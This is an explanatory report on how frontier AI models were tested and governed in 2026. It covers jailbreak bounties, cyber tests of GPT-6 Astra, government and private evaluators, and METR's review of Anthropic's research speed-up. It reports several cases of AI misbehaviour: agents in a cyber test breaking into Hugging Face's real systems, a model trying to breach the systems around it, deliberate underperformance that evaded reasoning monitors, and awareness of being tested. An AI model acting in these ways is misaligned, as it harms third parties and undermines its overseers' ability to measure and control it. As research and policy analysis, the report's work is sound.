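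The AI Security Institute tested some model-written protocols in a laboratory and found them workable. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is only limited evidence that the model helped, because motivated people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

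*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the stages of an attack. It finds that models already help so much with information that tests can barely measure further improvement, while their help with an entire operation, from design to use, is low and uncertain and doesn't rise steadily with each new model. On this view, a single uplift figure is misleading because it can overstate or understate the help a model gives. The paper describes trials with experts as the most relevant evidence for the entire operation, but finds that only Anthropic runs them, in a form that outsiders can't replicate.

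A small trial that finds no material help to novices can't rule it out. The developer Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the small sample and one extreme result allow only the conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because a sample too small to rank the two models is also too small to rule out that both help. The trial is more useful for Reflection's actual question, which was how much danger Beam would add when people could already use Kimi K3.

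The evidence supports the claim that tests using single questions underestimate how much a model can help with planning. It doesn't yet show how useful that help would be in the steps that require manual work, equipment and materials. Only laboratory trials can measure that, and they are slow. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as High risk in biology as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change the rating.

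### Searching for a way past the safeguards

A model's limits can distort a test of its safeguards. If a tester fails to get a model to write ransomware, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been unable to write it. Anthropic therefore chose cyberattack tasks that somewhat weaker models, at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so a failure on Fable 5 was good evidence that the safeguards had blocked the attempt.

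Outside testers mostly failed to complete the tasks. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task without success. ALICE, another security company, found that the filters treated borderline requests inconsistently, but could not complete any of the tasks. The public bug bounty produced two jailbreaks. Each worked on only one task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones.

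The private bounty targeted Fable 5 itself, and none of its about 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic then started paying those participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested. When a bounty pays only for success and the target is hard, participants can stop trying, and the lack of successful attempts then partly reflects people giving up.

Results also depend on who is testing. The UK AI Security Institute used its boundary-point technique to produce universal jailbreaks against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying the same technique to the Fable 5 safeguards and made some limited progress, but found no universal jailbreak. The newer safeguards may be stronger, or the institute may be better at using its own method, and one team's failure isn't enough to tell which.

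The institute had little time to test Fable 5, and Anthropic released the model before the testing was finished. The institute also had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it warned against using the number of days it spent testing to measure the strength of the safeguards.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The same caution applies to the AI Security Institute's best-known figure, a roughly 40-fold increase in the time an expert needed to jailbreak a model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second. The jailbreaks worked about equally well, getting answers to 98% and 89% of harmful requests.

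The expert used a published attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second. Expert hours therefore measure the time needed to discover an attack, and later attackers may need only minutes once it becomes public. A company can keep its model hard to attack only if it finds out about the attack and blocks it quickly.

The increase also doesn't apply to AI systems in general. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards outside biology were often much weaker. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards.

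Effort also grows quickly when companies automate the search. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. Few outside testers could afford to repeat such a search.

### Astra and unknown software flaws

OpenAI had to check an unusually demanding claim about GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. Under its policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

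Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this didn't establish that it could find new flaws or exploit unfamiliar ones, because the benchmark uses known flaws and Astra had probably read about some of them. When it failed to exploit one assigned flaw, it recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did well on these, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

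Security experts at OpenAI gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack. They supplied source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. An uplift trial, by contrast, tests what a person and a model can do together.

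Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and gained full control of it within 12 hours. An automated grader that checked only whether the attack worked could have accepted the first browser result despite the missing protections.

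This is stronger evidence than most test scores because the software was real and the attacks worked. Its main weakness is that two successes show only that Astra can successfully attack some hardened systems, while OpenAI's definition refers to many.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The lack of public internet access in Irregular's tests may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating because its own experts had watched the model succeed, though Irregular's results suggest that such successes are not yet routine.

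The UK AI Security Institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks. Mythos 5 completed one simulated attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. No model had completed an attack on a similar network with basic defences, though Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23. The institute notes that its ranges have no human defenders responding to attacks, which makes them easier than a well-run company's network. It expects that letting the model generate more text would improve the results.

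A model's test results depend heavily on the software that testers build around it to let it use tools and keep track of a task, and a team that doesn't refine this software will report a lower capability for the same model. After two weeks of work on such software, the AI Security Institute raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also reached a 25% success rate with only 13% as much text as the old version needed.

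Cyber tests can themselves cause harm. In one incident, AI agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security. Incidents in cyber tests also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

### Refusals and hidden underperformance

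A model can score low on a capability test because it refuses to answer. Refusals made a large difference on one of Astra's biology tests, a set of 60 unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI set the test's threshold at 80%, the score of a group of experts.

| How refusals count | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 63% |
| Not at all | About 86% |
| As right answers | 90% |

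OpenAI uses the last method, which gives an upper limit. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, uses the middle method in its own tests, and applying it to OpenAI's results gives the 86% figure. Astra falls below the threshold only if refusals count as wrong answers. A capability test shouldn't count them that way, because a jailbreak might get the same model to answer.

Testers can see when a model refuses to answer, but a deliberately wrong answer would look like a lack of knowledge. Researchers call giving such answers sandbagging. It is more plausible when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, because the model could then behave differently than it would in use.

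The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes sandbag (deliberately underperform) when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with Astra, which lowered its score on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. OpenAI also had monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

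When Astra was explicitly instructed to avoid detection, one monitor caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none. Simply telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning did not have this effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings mostly come from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade its monitors. They show that Astra can evade monitors, but not that it is inclined to. Still, they make a low score with innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence than it used to be.

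Anthropic noticed a milder version of the problem in its own biology tests. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dual-use or harmful tasks. Anthropic judged this too rare to change its conclusions. The final Mythos 5 often showed awareness of being tested, sometimes without putting it into words.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of how it chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. An exploit that works shows real capability, whether or not the model thought it was in a test. Good behaviour is more ambiguous, because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the simulated tests, and Astra never did. Astra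 may be better behaved, but OpenAI later added that readers should weigh such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### The newest models

Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, than in those of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also looks for evidence in monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside tests and studies of the models' internal workings.

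Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a newer exercise in which biologists worked on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model probably did help participants produce their reports, but that doesn't mean the plans in them would work. This is a reason for caution about Mythos 5's red teaming, in which the people who guided the model also graded the resulting scenarios and found them largely feasible.

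Graders estimated that the new reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, which points to an improvement. The estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, but that comparison is not informative because the rice exercise was a different task.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, also released in November, are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, the same as the first Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites a record score on a test in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments on a simulated system. A simulation can give an exact score but leaves out the practical difficulties that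 laboratory trials measure.

As models pass the automated tests, companies depend more on judgment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the previous system card, complains that the CB-2 evaluation has turned from formal tests into "largely vibe checks" for this reason. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but wants the company to say what result would have put the model above it. Before each expert exercise, Anthropic could state what feasibility score from independent graders would change its decision.

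## Government and independent testing before release

Anthropic designed most of the tests of Mythos 5, chose many of the outside testers and decided what the results meant. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to decide borderline cases in favour of releasing it. Government and independent testers don't share that motive, but they usually need the company's cooperation to get access to the model.

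Developers typically give testers access to a new model days or weeks before launch. Measuring what the model can do requires a version with few or no safeguards, while checking whether the safeguards hold requires the version that customers will use. The testers report to the developer, who may fix some of the problems before deciding whether to release the model. Some testers also report to a government, and some publish their findings.

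### Agreements with five developers

The main government tester in the US is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

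Developers frequently give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Such testing may be the most useful thing a government adds, because a company's biologists can judge whether a weapons plan looks workable, but people with security clearances may know from secret records what has worked before.

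CAISI can't block a release under these agreements. It describes their purpose as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements and keeping the government informed about what AI can do. The public learns little about the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

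The centre has since stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It still publishes other work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which the centre helped write under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. That is sensible advice after the Hugging Face break-in, but it doesn't show how a particular model performed.

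CAISSI has $10 million a year and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration will tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more money. More money would help the centre pay for large-scale testing. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used for one part of its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra would cost $600,000, or 6% of CAISSI's annual budget.

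### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a separate process on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order tells several agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

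The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. These partners could include operators of critical infrastructure, who would have time to strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public launch may be later still. Press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would be within the terms. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

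Thirty days is probably workable for tests of hacking ability. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser, and Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting its attack to Fable 5's safeguards. A laboratory trial with enough novices to produce a clear result could easily take longer than 30 days. The order avoids this problem by covering only cyber capabilities. But a model that was unusually good at virology and ordinary at hacking might never be covered, and the government would have to rely on the CAISI agreements to identify it.

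The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or clearance. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

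The government had also just shown that it could take a model offline by other means. On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) says the directive used export-control powers that the government had never applied to model access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

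The directive followed the Amazon researchers' report, so a bad result can stop a model in the US. However, the power to stop a model isn't part of the testing scheme, and the government hasn't published a standard for how bad a result has to be.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies that attended a White House meeting on August 4, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. But the administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

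Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people who attended briefings. According to attendees cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Other press reports, summarised by Protect Democracy, say that the review takes place in a secure environment where the government logs all access to the model, and that access by the company's own employees is limited. Strict limits would make it harder for the developer to fix problems while testing is still under way.

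The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can add a filter to a closed model after launch or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open model can't take it back once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is the last chance to act on a bad result. The practical argument for excluding open models is that a voluntary American scheme would be unlikely to cover many of the leading ones anyway, since developers such as the maker of Kimi K3 are Chinese.

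### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the government could catch a mistake. Astra's use of a remembered flaw on ExploitBench showed how easy such mistakes are to make, and a secret benchmark could have a similar weakness for years without outsiders noticing.

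Under the order, the Treasury, defence and homeland security departments build the benchmark together, and the NSA director has to consult other officials. But all of them belong to the same administration, so this isn't an outside check.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would use some of the 30 days, but the centres' existing contracts and staff would keep the cost down.

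The proposal would provide the government with assessors who are independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. They could still catch technical errors, which is the proposal's main purpose, but they might hesitate to challenge a decision that their sponsor had strong reasons to want.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan advocacy group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. It argued that state legislators, investors and independent evaluators had to make decisions without seeing the rules.

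The government replied on October 30 that it had found 30 records and was withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order, also seven pages long. The other 28 are messages that identify trusted partners to AI companies. The earliest is from June 25, so the government was already approving partners about five weeks before the date on the framework.

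The government gave national security as one reason for withholding the framework. That exemption applies only to classified information, yet in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Either the official spoke imprecisely or the government classified the framework later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter by early November.

### What secrecy protects

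The best argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. Scale AI kept the data from DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with CAISSI, private to prevent this, its head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Publishing the questions from a government cyber test might also reveal unfixed software flaws.

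A column in Semafor defends more of the secrecy. It argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which is valuable for both attack and defence and best kept private. It adds that the government has no proven method to hide yet, because the science is too young. Both points may be true, but they make the framework less useful as evidence of safety, because it could fully succeed in informing the security services and still give the public no reason to trust a model.

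Neither argument requires the government to hide the rules. AILuminate's prompts and judge are secret, but the standard the judge applies is public. The government could similarly publish how long reviews last, who may qualify as a trusted partner and what happens when a model does badly. Publishing the exact threshold would be riskier, since a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

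### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has more money than CAISSI and has tested some of the same models. It employs about 100 people and has £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, according to a *New York Times* article in The Indian Express. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million at about an eighth of the institute's, which implies about $80 million a year for the institute. The £360 million would last about six years at that rate, so comparing it directly with CAISSI's annual budget exaggerates the difference.

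The institute pays staff below the senior ranks up to £145,000, and many employees turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. It can therefore attract skilled people who believe in the work, but it may struggle to keep them.

The institute has no regulatory power. When its testers break a model's safeguards, they tell the developer, who tries to fix the problem and reports back. The testers don't learn how developers train their models, so they can't check whether the training data included the test questions, which limits what they can conclude from a test score. The institute publishes some of its research and shares the rest only with certain companies and government agencies.

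The UK institute's access to models depends on the goodwill of both developers and the US government. In April it was the only government body outside the US to get Anthropic's first Mythos model for testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September the US administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

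Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, explaining that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In October the US administration dropped its request, according to a *Telegraph* report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's skills and budget had not changed in those few weeks, but for a time it could not count on having access to the models it was set up to test.

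### Private evaluators

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving more work to private evaluators, but that there are many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Developers can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them.

Developers often pay the security firms that test their models before launch. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to give it access to their models. An evaluator that expects to ask for access to the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, even if the developer isn't paying it.

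Control over publication may matter even more than payment. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that a competent evaluator finds half the time. A company hires three evaluators, who work independently. If it can publish whichever report it likes, the chance that it has at least one clean report to show is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If a developer has to publish all three evaluation reports, and each independently has a 50% chance of being clean, the chance that all three are clean is 12.5%. The evaluators are equally honest and skilled whether or not the developer can choose which reports to publish. An independent evaluation therefore needs an agreement, made before the work starts, that the evaluator can publish the result and describe any limits on access. The developer should also not be able to end the contract because of a bad finding.

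Private checks are about to become more common in the US. Leading developers joined a voluntary safety accord with the Trump administration in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. An independent committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by January 31, 2027. The companies have until the same date to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor could start a month before the full set of standards exists. Each company will hire its own auditor, so the problem of companies paying the auditors who check them remains unsolved.

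Independent testing also doesn't help if the method is poor. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of a paper on testing AI agents, told the Associated Press there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they can pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way.

### What the EU code asks for

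The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

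Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer sends the external evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, or explains why there are none.

These terms address several problems with private evaluators, since a developer can't quietly skip the evaluation. But the developer still picks the evaluator and is the first to judge whether a new model is similar enough to an old one, which is hard to do without testing the new model. The reports go to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

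The AI Act itself has more force than the code. From August 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so this power is mainly useful after launch.

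### Outside tests and a developer's own scores

| Source of evidence | Access to the model | Who sees the results | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own classifier scores | Complete | The developer, who publishes selected figures | The developer's own decision |
| CAISI agreements | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | The developer and the government | None |
| August framework | Up to 30 days, closed models only | The government | None in the order itself |
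| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, without training details | The developer and the government, with some published | None |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the developer allows | Depends on the contract | None |
| EU code and AI Act | External evaluation, with two exceptions | The AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

A developer's classifier scores are the best evidence of how often users encounter false alarms and whether that rate changes from week to week. The scores don't show what the model could do without the classifier or how much harm the classifier misses. Skilled outside testers can investigate both if they have access to the model without its classifier.

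If outside testers break into a hardened system with the model's help, the attack worked no matter who paid them or how much time they had. When testers find nothing, the significance of that result depends heavily on who paid them and on their time, skill and access. Readers therefore most need to know the terms of a test when it finds nothing, and for the August framework those terms are secret.

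An outside test also covers only the version tested. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch. Evidence from June about the underlying model's abilities was still relevant, but tests of the old classifier could not show how well the new one worked. A government centre could measure the miss rates that Anthropic left out of its announcements. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards institute, CAISSI's parent body, already runs a programme that tests models on data it keeps from developers. The institute could extend that programme to safety classifiers.

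## Governance review in AI companies and regulated fields

Test results inform a governance review but don't determine its outcome. The developer assembles a file of evidence, and reviewers question it and judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The process ends in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Frontier AI companies mostly review themselves, under rules they wrote and can change, whereas a medical device maker has to satisfy an outside body that can keep the device off the market.

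### Thresholds and the people who apply them

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's CB-2 for novel weapons and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Companies write thresholds before a model reaches them, when there is less commercial pressure to be lenient.

AI companies can change their safety commitments after making them. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without those detailed tests. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy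 of the policy but had not noted it in the main version history.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, depends more on argument and less on fixed commitments. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must agree to major advances in capability. The company also says it will work towards comprehensive outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

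Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to July 15. It breaks its case into numbered claims, so a reviewer can accept one step and reject the next. On misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend), it argues that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low. It then argues that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if a severe problem had gone unnoticed. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment. A model can spot contradictions in a long document, but its endorsement is weak evidence that such models can be trusted.

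*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, notes that two of the four risk ratings had worsened since February, though none was above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because the models had reached the top of its best tests. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to examine that part of the report.

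### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold for automated research as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. The worry is that faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development.

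METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training data on computing and efficiency, staff numbers, and records of how much employees used AI. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

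The data included models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try these models. The assessment was therefore a review of Anthropic's evidence, unlike METR's hands-on testing elsewhere.

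### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

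acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 / yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

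The speed-up estimated from the scores falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The philosopher Toby Ord also got about 1.4 by treating one model, Mythos, as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that readers could see. That defence is fair, but it leaves outsiders unable to settle the dispute.

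METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, while other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff polls were much less useful. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but a researcher who codes 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Brinsa notes that staff voted with emoji in an informal Slack poll, and that METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

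METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further within a year. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data, so it was not confident about this.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to the public version of the August risk report, AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which expressed less certainty. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and described an overestimate as more likely than an underestimate, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

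METR was right about the wording of the public sentence, which made a distinction that the evidence couldn't support. Nobody can measure a rate of research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It disagrees about the threshold, because it thinks the models may plausibly have crossed it by then.

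The dispute also depends on what counts towards the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR's headline figure includes every cause of faster progress. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8:

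1 + (0.80 × 1.0) = 1.8

On that reading, Anthropic was still slightly below the threshold of two in October. But the 80% is a guess and the doubling is uncertain, so the true factor could easily be above or below two. A policy with a numerical threshold also has to specify what the company will do when the range of plausible estimates includes that number. The company could act once its best estimate passes two, or as soon as it can no longer rule two out. On METR's figures, the second rule would have applied earlier.

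### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. METR says the material it could not publish included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying the full report ran to about 100 pages.

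Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster". This argument is strong for descriptions of techniques but weaker for estimates of Anthropic's progress, since a rival learns less from a growth rate than from the method behind it.

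METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

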